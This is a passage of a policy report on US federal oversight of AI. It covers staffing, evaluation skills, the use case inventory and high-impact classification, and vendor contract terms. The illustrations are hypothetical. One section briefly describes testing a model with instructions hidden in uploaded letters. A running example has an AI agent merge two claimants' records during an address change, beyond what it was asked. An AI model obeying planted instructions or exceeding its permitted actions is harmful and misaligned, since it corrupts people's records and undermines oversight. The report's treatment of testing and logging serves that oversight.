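Agencies formally laid off only about 450 of them. Most of the others retired, resigned or took the administration's deferred resignation offer, although many former employees told reporters they had left under threat of layoffs or because the workplace had become toxic. Barbaccia conceded there had been "quite a bit of disruption", but said in January 2026 that the government had not seen major system disruptions across the board.

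Most of the 19,519 were probably not AI specialists, and the figure doesn't show how many people who could test a model have left. It still matters to a chief AI officer because a team of three depends on colleagues elsewhere who know where the claims system keeps its records and can explain why two records look like duplicates.

The loss of AI specialists is harder to measure. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argued that many were still on probation in February 2025, which made them easy to dismiss. It inferred this from the dates of job listings and had no personnel records to show who left. Its evidence is firmer for the loss of whole teams. The Trump administration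 eliminated 18F, a digital services unit at GSA, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, its cost-cutting initiative. Langevin also counted the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps among the losses, and concluded that it is now difficult to determine where federal AI specialists work or how many remain.

### Rehiring since 2025

The main effort to rebuild staffing is the U.S. Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025) reported a target of 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026. Most would enter at grade GS-13 or GS-14, with salaries of roughly $130,000 to $195,000.

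Tech Force hiring was slow at first. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that ten people had started work. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, blamed a "heavyweight process" and confusion among agencies' personnel offices about how the usual hiring rules applied. Late that month, the program's director said that about 200 people had been hired, though most had presumably not started yet, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the total had reached about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal of 1,000.

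Five hundred engineers is twice what the Biden-era drive hired in its first year, though that drive, unlike Tech Force, was specifically for AI. It is also equal to about 3% of the net loss of technical staff in 2025.

Langevin criticized the emphasis on early-career hires over building agencies' lasting capacity. But a 25-year-old who has spent three years building software with language models may well know more about prompt injection than a veteran manager of federal networks. The two-year term seems the bigger weakness, because it takes time to learn a benefits program well enough to recognize a subtly wrong answer, and the engineer may leave soon after. A House bill would give such fellows a quicker route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). OPM has also told agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their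 staffing plans (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

Agencies appear to be hiring few permanent AI staff. For its study of AI adoption, Brookings collected more than 165,000 federal job listings in seven occupations, posted from January 2016 to March 2026. The author narrowed these to about 56,000 technical listings, using keywords that a language model drafted and she revised. Only about 1,600 of those, just under 3%, explicitly mentioned AI skills. The annual number rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024. The study found that agencies had posted only 160 listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

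The count of listings is a rough measure of demand, because one listing can lead to several hires or to none, and Brookings noted that some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption don't mention AI. The fall is still large, and it came while agencies were reporting a fast-growing number of AI uses. Interviewees also said technical staff had few chances of promotion, so many had to move to another agency or leave government to advance.

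### The skills that evaluation needs

A person who builds AI tools can't necessarily evaluate them. The invented agency's three staff would need at least four skills to find the faults in its chat tool, and one person is unlikely to have all four.

The first is test design. Someone has to write questions whose right answers the agency knows, in the words claimants use. The set should include questions the model ought to pass to a human, because otherwise the test won't show whether an update has stopped it from doing so. The team should also ask each question several times, since the same model can answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. Most of this work needs a claims specialist more than an engineer.

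A competent statistician may help this team more than several extra readers, because the team has to know how many answers to read. Suppose that 1% of the tool's answers are wrong, and an update raises this to 2%. A random sample of 100 answers is far too small to detect the change reliably, since even at the higher rate it has about a 13% chance of containing no errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 2,300 answers from before the update and 2,300 from after it. At two minutes per answer, one month's sample takes about 77 hours to read. Three people can do that, but they could not read all 40,000 answers.

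Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the system fail. A tester would upload letters with instructions hidden in white type, in footnotes or in a scanned image, and see which instructions the model follows. Security staff are used to thinking like attackers, but they more often look for ways into a network than for sentences that mislead a model.

The team would catch the agent that merged two records by analyzing logs. The system has to log every action the agent takes, and someone has to search the logs for actions that don't match the request, such as a merge during an address change. A good data analyst can do this if the logs exist and the officer can get access to them.

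Agencies say little about how many people they have with these skills. Wang and colleagues examined the 42 compliance plans that agencies had published by October 2024. In 37 of them, agencies planned training or other resources to develop AI talent internally. General training on what AI can do is useful, but it doesn't teach staff skills such as choosing a sample size. Only five agencies mentioned setting up a dedicated AI team, and seven more planned to expand one. A shortage of talent and expertise was among the most common barriers agencies reported, and officers said in interviews that they lacked evaluation frameworks.

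Federal job categories also do little to show how many people test models. The seven occupations that Brookings searched include statistics, data science and computer engineering, but none is specific to testing models. A statistician at the benefits agency might spend all day on unemployment forecasts or all day on the chat tool, and the personnel data would look the same. Contractors complicate the count further. They helped develop 72% of the fully deployed 2025 AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development, so some of the people who best understand a model's faults may work for the company that sold it.

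An outsider can learn even less about a team's capacity from a roster of officers. GovCIO's list gives one name for GSA, which has an AI safety team, and would also give one name for an agency whose officer works alone. An agency marked "Unknown" could have a capable deputy and six good analysts who keep testing models while the top post is empty, or it could have nobody. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how many hours staff spent testing models last month and whether they could get the logs when they asked.

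## Finding AI uses and deciding which are high-impact

The three staff at the benefits agency can test only the AI they know about. They find it mainly through the use case inventory, which the chief AI officer must maintain. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* told agencies what to list in the most recent full round and which details to give. OMB clarified its instructions in both 2024 and 2025, so the instructions for the 2026 inventory may differ somewhat.

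### How a use enters the inventory

The chief AI officer's staff send each office a data call asking what AI it uses. M-25-21 does not define a use case, but OMB defined one for the inventory as a "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. The office must answer several questions about each candidate use case.

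1. Is it AI? OMB counts even very simple machine learning but leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote.
2. Is it exempt? National security systems are, and so is most research. Research still counts if the agency means to use the result itself, or if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals.
3. Is it one of 20 common commercial uses that an agency may report together?
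4. If not, what stage has it reached? Agencies must list uses in development, in pilots and in operation, and must keep a retired use on the list for one more year.
5. Is it high-impact? Such a use needs its own entry even if it is one of the 20 common kinds.

AI inside other software counts too, and so does AI that a contractor built. OMB told offices that were unsure to report the use.

All of this depends on someone in the office recognizing the AI. If a vendor adds a "summarize" button to case-management software that the agency bought years ago, the manager may not think to report it when the data call arrives. Brookings interviewed federal employees and found that some offices don't know what to report or in how much detail. Some agencies listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as AI uses, sometimes more than once, while others left them out.

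The 20 common uses include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code, sorting email and searching for agency information. An agency certifies that it has such a use, and one certification can cover any number of offices. This avoids repeated entries for the same software. The Federal Reserve, for example, posts its individual and consolidated uses as separate spreadsheets under the heading *AI Use Case Inventory*. But the 20 uses also cover most of what an office worker does with a general chatbot, so an agency could report chatbot use by thousands of employees in a few lines. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

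Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, and publish them by January 28, 2026. OMB let them withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure, but not to avoid embarrassment. A tool that an agency launches in February might not appear until the following winter, although OMB encourages continuous updates. An officer who wants to catch model faults needs those updates, because a chat tool can give nearly half a million answers in a year.

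### What an entry records

Each entry has up to 23 fields. Some identify the use by name, bureau, stage, topic and start date. Others describe what problem the AI should solve, what it outputs, who built it, what data went into it, whether it involves personal information and whether it has an authorization to operate. Once a high-impact use is fully deployed, nine more fields apply, covering testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback.

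Most of the nine items are multiple-choice questions about whether a safeguard exists. For example, an agency reports whether it tested the AI before launch but not how many answers the AI got wrong. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards, counting "in process" as missing. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* found that the free-text descriptions are typically one sentence long.

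For model behavior risk, the more serious gap is that OMB doesn't ask for the model's name or version. Agencies give the vendor's name, but one vendor may sell several models, and several vendors may resell the same one. An officer who learns that a particular model has started inventing deadlines therefore can't search the standard inventory for every use that runs on it. The inventory also has no field for the records an AI agent can change or the tools it can use.

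### Totals and missing entries

The number of reported uses has grown about fivefold in two years.

| Inventory year | Uses reported | Uses in the class that needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | No comparable class |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 351 "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" (16.5%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 "high-impact" (12.3%) |

Published growth rates for 2025 differ because OMB revised the 2024 total. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses. Several agencies had missed the 2024 deadline, and FedScoop found that the updated list had 2,133 uses, which makes the increase 69%. About half of the 2025 uses were deployed or in pilots.

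Federal agencies' uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, have grown faster than their other AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while those agencies' total AI uses roughly doubled.

Part of the overall growth comes from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's use had not changed much and that the agency had begun to include research and development. NASA was also one of the two agencies that reported the most uses in fiscal year 2022, so its low 2024 figure is probably a poor measure of how much AI it was using.

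GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed the fiscal 2022 AI inventories of the large civilian agencies, 20 of which reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had data that was wrong or missing, such as a use's life cycle stage, and two had listed items they later decided weren't AI. GAO recommended that all 15 fix their inventories. Homeland Security responded with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps.

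The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory until March 2026, although the requirement had been in development since 2020. Its officials told GAO they couldn't determine why, and cited poor documentation and turnover among the responsible staff. An inventory depends on a few people knowing they are responsible for it, and chief AI officers have also been replaced quickly.

### The high-impact test

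A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of several protected interests. These include civil rights and privacy; access to jobs, credit, housing and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and sensitive government assets.

At a benefits agency, it is usually easy to tell whether a decision has a significant effect, because losing a benefit plainly does. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The Office of Management and Budget doesn't define "principal basis" in M-25-21. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so adding a human signature doesn't rule that out. The memo also refers to "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so AI can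 be one of several.

Agencies have read the phrase differently. Brookings found that within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Customs and Border Protection's reading fits OMB's wording better. Two Justice Department offices appear to have listed the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, one as high-impact and the other as not high-impact.

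The Biden administration's test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the matched uses with the older risk labels, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label. Most classifications stayed the same under the new test, but its wording gave agencies a reason to remove some labels.

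Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover tools that don't affect the outcome, such as a spell-checker used on a denial letter.

### Presumptions and how agencies rebut them

Section 6 of M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include controlling vehicles that could injure people, diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who seek entry, deciding on benefits and loans, detecting fraud against government services, and screening applicants for federal jobs. A use outside the list can still meet the definition. FedScoop noted that the new examples no longer mention election integrity or imitating a person's voice or likeness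 without consent.

Officials must notify the chief AI officer in writing when they rebut the presumption that a use is high-impact, but the wording leaves a loophole. OMB presumes a use to be high-impact only when AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which is the point in dispute. A manager could argue that the chat tool is not a principal basis for anything, so the presumption never arose and no notice is due. The more sensible reading is that the subject matter triggers the notice. Otherwise officials would have to document their reasoning only after it was settled that the AI was a principal basis.

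In the 2025 inventory, agencies labeled 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. The chief AI officer can at least see these 110, but gets no notice of a use that a manager never placed in a presumed category, or one that went onto the consolidated list. The power to reopen a determination helps only if the officer looks for uses to review. An easy way to start would be to search the inventory for entries that involve personal information, output a score or recommendation about individuals, and lack the high-impact label.

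FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's (SBA) inspector general found an AI pilot missing from the agency's inventory. The pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed it met the high-impact definition, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The SBA and its inspector general may have had different decisions in mind. A flag could be the main reason for investigating a borrower but play no part in a later decision to prosecute, which would rest on other evidence. OMB doesn't say which decision counts. But the inspector general had the better case, because a fraud investigation is significant for a small business and OMB lists fraud detection among the categories it presumes to be high-impact. The SBA had not yet set up a process for identifying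 high-impact uses, but it accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create such a process.

### OPM's memo on hiring

Federal hiring is also on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. But OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advised agencies on August 27 that many uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. It lists four groups of such uses: drafting job announcements and interview questions, supporting the evaluation of applicants (including résumé screening), checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

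OPM reasons that a decision rests on whatever justifies it. If an official reads the underlying application, weighs it against the job requirements and records a conclusion, the decision is justified by that review rather than by the AI's summary. OPM called this inquiry "functional, not formal". If officials simply approve what the AI produced, the use is high-impact despite the nominal review. In OPM's view, even using AI to rank candidates can be not high-impact if each score traces back to the agency's own scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official can check how the AI arrived at it.

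The memo doesn't bind agencies to a classification. OPM consulted OMB but offered the assessments as its own views, and each agency must still make its own determination and document it for the chief AI officer. OPM's sample wording commits the agency to revisit the determination if the tool changes materially or if audits show that the human review isn't working as described. An officer could usefully include that commitment in every determination, so that the agency reviews its decision after a vendor update that materially changes the tool.

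In its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM said agencies had been too cautious about the high-impact standard and put the average time to hire at 87 days. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the guidance generally a positive step but objected that a tool can have a large influence on who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

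OPM's conditions are stricter than that criticism suggests, but following them can take away the time savings that justify buying the tool. Suppose an AI reviews 300 applications and recommends rejecting 240. An official who reads all 240 in full saves little time, while skimming the summaries would save days but make the use high-impact under OPM's standard. The agency writes its determination before it knows which the official will do in a busy week. The chief AI officer could find out afterward from the system's logs, if they record which files the official opened. If the official opened only 20 of the 240, the chief AI officer would have good grounds to reopen the determination.

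### One model, three uses

Suppose the benefits agency buys one chat model and uses it in three ways. Employees use it to draft emails. It summarizes case files for examiners, who decide claims. It also recommends which claims to deny, and an examiner signs each decision.

| Use | Inventory | Classification | Minimum practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting staff emails | Consolidated list | Not high-impact | None required |
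| Summarizing case files | Own entry, or perhaps the consolidated list | Open to dispute | Required only if the agency calls it high-impact |
| Recommending denials | Own entry, with the nine extra fields once deployed | High-impact | All seven, unless the officer grants a waiver |

The emails are easy to classify. The recommendations are nearly as easy, because deciding benefit claims is presumed high-impact and an examiner who signs a recommended denial is probably relying on the recommendation. A manager might follow OPM's reasoning and argue that examiners review every file independently, but would need good evidence that they do.

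The summaries may or may not be high-impact, depending on how examiners use them, and that may vary within the same office. A summary is a principal basis for the decision if examiners read it instead of the file, but not if they read the whole file and use the summary only to find their way around. A hurried office might list case-file summaries under "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report," one of the 20 common uses, without checking which is happening.

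Now the vendor updates the model, and the new version tends to overlook pages in the middle of long documents. It misses one of the sender's questions in a long email thread, and the employee adds the answer by hand and forgets about it. It leaves a doctor's letter on page 47 out of a case summary. When it evaluates the same claim, it recommends denial for lack of medical evidence.

The examiner checks the recommendation against the summary, finds no doctor's letter there either, and signs. The two outputs agree because the same model produced both with the same fault. The agency has a human check on its high-impact use, but the examiner relies on a summary that nobody had to test. The employees who use the model all day to draft emails were best placed to notice the fault early, but the agency had no duty to collect their complaints.

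### Whether to regulate by use

OMB wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk from a use's intended purpose, which also helps agencies with limited staff. Suppose the benefits agency has 60 uses, of which seven are high-impact, about the government-wide share. If a proper assessment takes 40 hours, the seven take 280 hours, which the officer's three staff could finish in under three weeks. Assessing all 60 would take them five months, by which time some of the models would have changed. Most of the extra work would go to uses like email drafting, where people usually catch the errors.

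Regulating by use also covers simple systems that can cause harm. A statistical score that helps decide who leaves prison early can do more damage than the most advanced language model does when summarizing a meeting, yet a rule limited to powerful models would not cover the score. General testing of a model would not replace testing each use, because a model can do well on broad tests and still get an agency's appeals rule wrong.

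The inventory doesn't show when several uses share a model, and so could share its faults. In the example, one entry is a line on a consolidated list, one is in dispute and one has full safeguards, and no field connects them. Agencies don't report which model each use runs on, so it's impossible to tell from the inventory how common this is across government. OMB counts the risks that arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, so it recognized the danger in uses like the summaries, but it didn't require the minimum practices for them.

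AI agents fit OMB's definition of high-impact even less well. The definition covers "actions" as well as decisions, so an agent meant to close claims would clearly be high-impact. But a manager who classified the address-correcting agent by its harmless purpose would reasonably call it low-impact, even though its permissions let it close a live claim. Classifying agents by the most serious action they can take would fix much of this problem, but more of them would need assessment. An agency could avoid the extra assessments by narrowing agents' permissions, which would be better anyway.

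General chatbots raise a related problem, because employees use them in ways the agency never approved. An examiner who pastes a case file into the office chatbot and asks whether to deny the claim has created a high-impact use, but the inventory still lists the chatbot only for drafting documents.

Classifying by use is still the better way to decide where the expensive safeguards go, but the agency also has reason to keep a second record by model. M-25-21 does not prohibit the chief AI officer from adding columns to the inventory for the model, its version and the actions it can take. When the denial recommendations went wrong, the officer could then look up the other two uses and warn their managers the same day. But the officer can fill in the version column only if the vendor discloses which model is running and when it changes.

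## What contracts can require of model vendors

A vendor may have no duty to tell an agency which model is running, or that the model has changed, unless the contract requires it. Agencies mostly buy models they can't inspect. At the benefits agency, for example, the vendor keeps the model and its training and test records.

A contract can make up for some of this by requiring the vendor to provide documentation, give notice of model changes, let the agency run its own tests, keep logs and report incidents. It can also give the agency the right to stop using the model. The agency has most of its leverage before it signs. Once the chat tool is answering 40,000 questions a month, the vendor has much less reason to agree to new terms.

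### The general buying rules

OMB's rules for buying AI systems and services of all kinds are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued on the same day as M-25-21. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), OMB told agencies to write contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy, vendor lock-in, testing and risk management. Agencies should also determine early whether a system is likely to support a high-impact use, and state in the solicitation what documentation bidders must provide.

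OMB encourages agencies to test a product before awarding the contract and wants them to be able to keep evaluating it afterward. For independent evaluations, an agency should use data that resembles what the system will handle in practice and that the vendor can't see, because a vendor that has seen the test questions can tune the model to answer them. The benefits agency could use old questions from claimants, with the names removed.

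M-25-22 is weaker on changes to a model. It only has agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components, so an agency can decide not to require them.

OMB's rules bind agencies and apply to a vendor only through the terms of its contract. The contracting officer, who has the authority to sign and change contracts, enforces those terms. A chief AI officer who isn't also the chief information officer has no authority to approve the purchase, and so has to influence it earlier. The best way to do that is probably through the team of specialists that M-25-22 tells agencies to convene for AI purchases. If the chief AI officer's staff are on that team, they can ask for a clause on model updates while bidders are still competing.

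### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO examined 13 AI purchases in depth at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at GSA. It read 44 contracts and agreements that these agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. It also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department, mainly about government-wide work at its standards institute, NIST. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't show how common any problem is across government.

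Officials at all five agencies described difficulties in the same six areas:

1. **Access to experts.** VA officials buying a tool to help assess veterans' claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor.
2. **Rights to data and intellectual property.** The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state partners because it had not secured the rights at the outset.
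3. **Slow purchasing.** VA leaders said an ordinary contract could take two years to award.
4. **Requirements and contract terms.** Maven, a military program that searches imagery for potential targets, began without documented requirements, and officials found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables.
5. **Early testing and continuous evaluation.** NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.
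6. **Pricing.** One proposal to the Army would have cost about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year in license fees. The Army turned it down.

The third and fifth problems are connected. In both cases, the agency got its AI quickly but had less say over the terms. FEMA wanted a tool to help communities draft disaster plans, and it ordered from an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA was buying maintenance-tracking software, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not required.

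GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA each require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared repository that GSA runs. All four agencies agreed. In one of GAO's examples, FEMA staff noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then decided to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing about the problem. Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that it had retired the tool.

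The review can't show whether M-25-22 works, because the agencies had awarded all 44 contracts and agreements before OMB issued the memo. GAO's findings on agency policies are also as of September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them.

### The rules on model outputs

M-25-22 mostly covers how agencies buy AI, while OMB's second memorandum, M-26-04, covers what a model produces. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), as the second memorandum is titled, carries out Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. OMB issued the memorandum on December 11, 2025, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

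The order has two principles. Under **truth-seeking**, a language model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under **ideological neutrality**, a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its responses toward "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

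The memorandum covers any large language model that an agency buys, whether it drafts staff emails or recommends denying claims, so it is broader than the rules for high-impact AI. It does not cover national security systems or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Models under a free, open-source license are also exempt, although agencies should still check them before use. Agencies have had to include the requirements in new solicitations since the memorandum came out. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract.

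At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Large developers already produce most of this material for all their customers. A general email inbox is enough to satisfy the fourth item. The benefits agency would not learn from any of it how the model handles the appeals rule.

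An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggested that public-facing tools might. The optional evidence includes what the vendor did in training to improve factual accuracy, the methods and results of its bias tests, its content filters, and any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. It also includes the standing instructions that guide the model when information is incomplete or ambiguous. Those instructions could be valuable to the benefits agency, because they might explain why a new version answers questions that the old one passed to a human. But agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

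To enforce these requirements, the agency should label the relevant ones in the contract as material to eligibility and payment, so that it can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to give their own staff a way to report violations. Vought assigned none of this to chief AI officers, so an officer who wants to see those reports has to arrange access. The reports are worth reading because a report that the chat tool gave someone the wrong deadline, for example, is a complaint about truth-seeking.

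### Whether anyone can measure the principles

Vought set no passing score for either principle and required no particular test. Truth-seeking is easier to check, because an agency can count how often the model gives, for example, a false appeal deadline. Such a count is harder to defend when the facts are disputed, because someone must first decide whether the reliable information really is contradictory.

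The memorandum's example of a neutrality test is a set of prompt pairs. A tester might ask for the best case for raising unemployment benefits, then for the best case for cutting them, and compare how often the model refuses, how long its answers are and how many caveats it adds. Large gaps across hundreds of pairs would be good evidence of a slant. But equal treatment isn't always neutral. When the evidence favors one side, a model that makes both cases look equally strong falls short on truth-seeking. Output tests also can't establish that a developer encoded a judgment intentionally. An agency would need evidence of what the developer did in training to establish that.

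Critics object to the principles' vagueness and the power it gives officials. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the government to test for bias, but worried that a phrase like "unsolicited ideological content" could be used to reject vendors over content the government dislikes. Contractors also object that they can't promise neutrality in a model that another company built.

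Some of these objections overstate the memorandum's demands. It directs agencies to collect enough information to judge whether outputs are neutral, but doesn't require vendors to guarantee neutrality, and it reserves termination for a vendor that refuses to fix an identified problem. This works when a model states a false appeal deadline, because both sides can look up the rule. It works much less well for ideology, because an official has to identify the violation and the vendor has no agreed test for disputing it. The neutrality principle therefore seems too vague to support a fair termination except in the most blatant cases.

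### GSA's contract clause

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so a clause in them can apply to vendors across the government. It released a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, after the government's "very public breakup" with the AI company Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*).

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, pointed out that GSA left this phrase undefined. The draft banned foreign AI systems and made the contractor responsible for every company behind its product. It also barred a system from refusing lawful government requests because of the vendor's own policies. Some of those refusals are safeguards,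 so this term would have left agencies to do more of the safeguarding themselves.

GSA published a second draft in June, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare called a significant revision (*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The new draft covered only contracts in which a large language model would process government data. It added protection for trade secrets and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments.

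The final version of the clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley Rein alert, reported that GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of preapproved vendors and prices. An agency that buys through its own contract would have to write similar terms itself.

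The terms that matter most for model behavior changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Same, with weaker duties when another company retires the model |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Same |
| Agency's own automated tests | Vendor must provide the tools | Vendor must make best efforts to provide them |
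| Logs | Summary of intermediate steps, with reasons for routing decisions and full sources | Summary of what the system actually performs and records |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the cause was a breach of the two principles | No more than 25% of the order's value |

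The testing right is probably the most valuable of these. The government may run its own benchmarks on the product as the vendor has configured it for government users. Testing the configured product matters because the same model can behave differently when given other instructions or documents. Under GSA's March draft, the government could also keep its test questions secret from the vendor.

The logging term would help with the agent that merged two claimants' records. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology blogger's reading of the final text, reported that the summary must be available through a documented interface with an audit trail. GSA warned in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but for the merged records the officer mainly needs to know what the agent did. The greater risk is that the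 system never recorded the merge, because if a required logging function doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer something else in the meantime.

Incident reporting requirements are of limited use for problems with model behavior. The March draft required a report within 72 hours of discovering an incident, but it used the definition in FISMA, the federal information security law, which concerns threats to information and systems. That definition clearly covers a leaked claim file, but probably not a confident wrong answer to an ordinary question. The final version requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. If a model gave a false deadline, the vendor would have to report it only if the error amounted to such a violation. One wrong answer rarely would, because the vendor promises only "reasonable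 efforts" at accuracy.

### Notice of a changed model

If the final clause had applied to the benefits agency's update and the vendor had planned to retire the old model, the agency should have had 15 or 30 days with both versions. Comparing them properly means reading about 4,600 answers, which takes about 153 hours. Three people have roughly 250 working hours in 15 days, so they could do it if they put most other work aside and had the questions ready. GSA did not define "major" or "minor" in the March draft, which would let a vendor determine how long the agency gets by how it numbers its versions.

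The seven-day notice is for changes that materially increase bias, weaken guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrade performance or truthfulness. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, which may be long after the change itself. If the vendor takes three weeks to notice and then uses all seven days, the new model will have given about 37,000 answers before the agency is notified.

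The vendor might also never send a notice, because its new model is better on average and it sees no degradation. The agency could reasonably argue that answering questions the old model passed to a human is a weaker behavioral constraint, but the vendor would have to notice this change before reporting it, and its tests are unlikely to include one agency's eligibility rules. A simpler term would require notice of every change of model version, whatever the vendor thinks of its effects. An agency could negotiate for that term in its own order, and the officer could then record the new version in the inventory's version column.

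The notice must also reach the right person. GSA's March draft names "the Government" as the recipient of the warning about harmful changes, and the contracting officer as the recipient of several other notices. A contracting officer may handle dozens of contracts and not know that a new model version matters. The contract can name the chief AI officer's team as a recipient at no cost.

### Who answers for someone else's model

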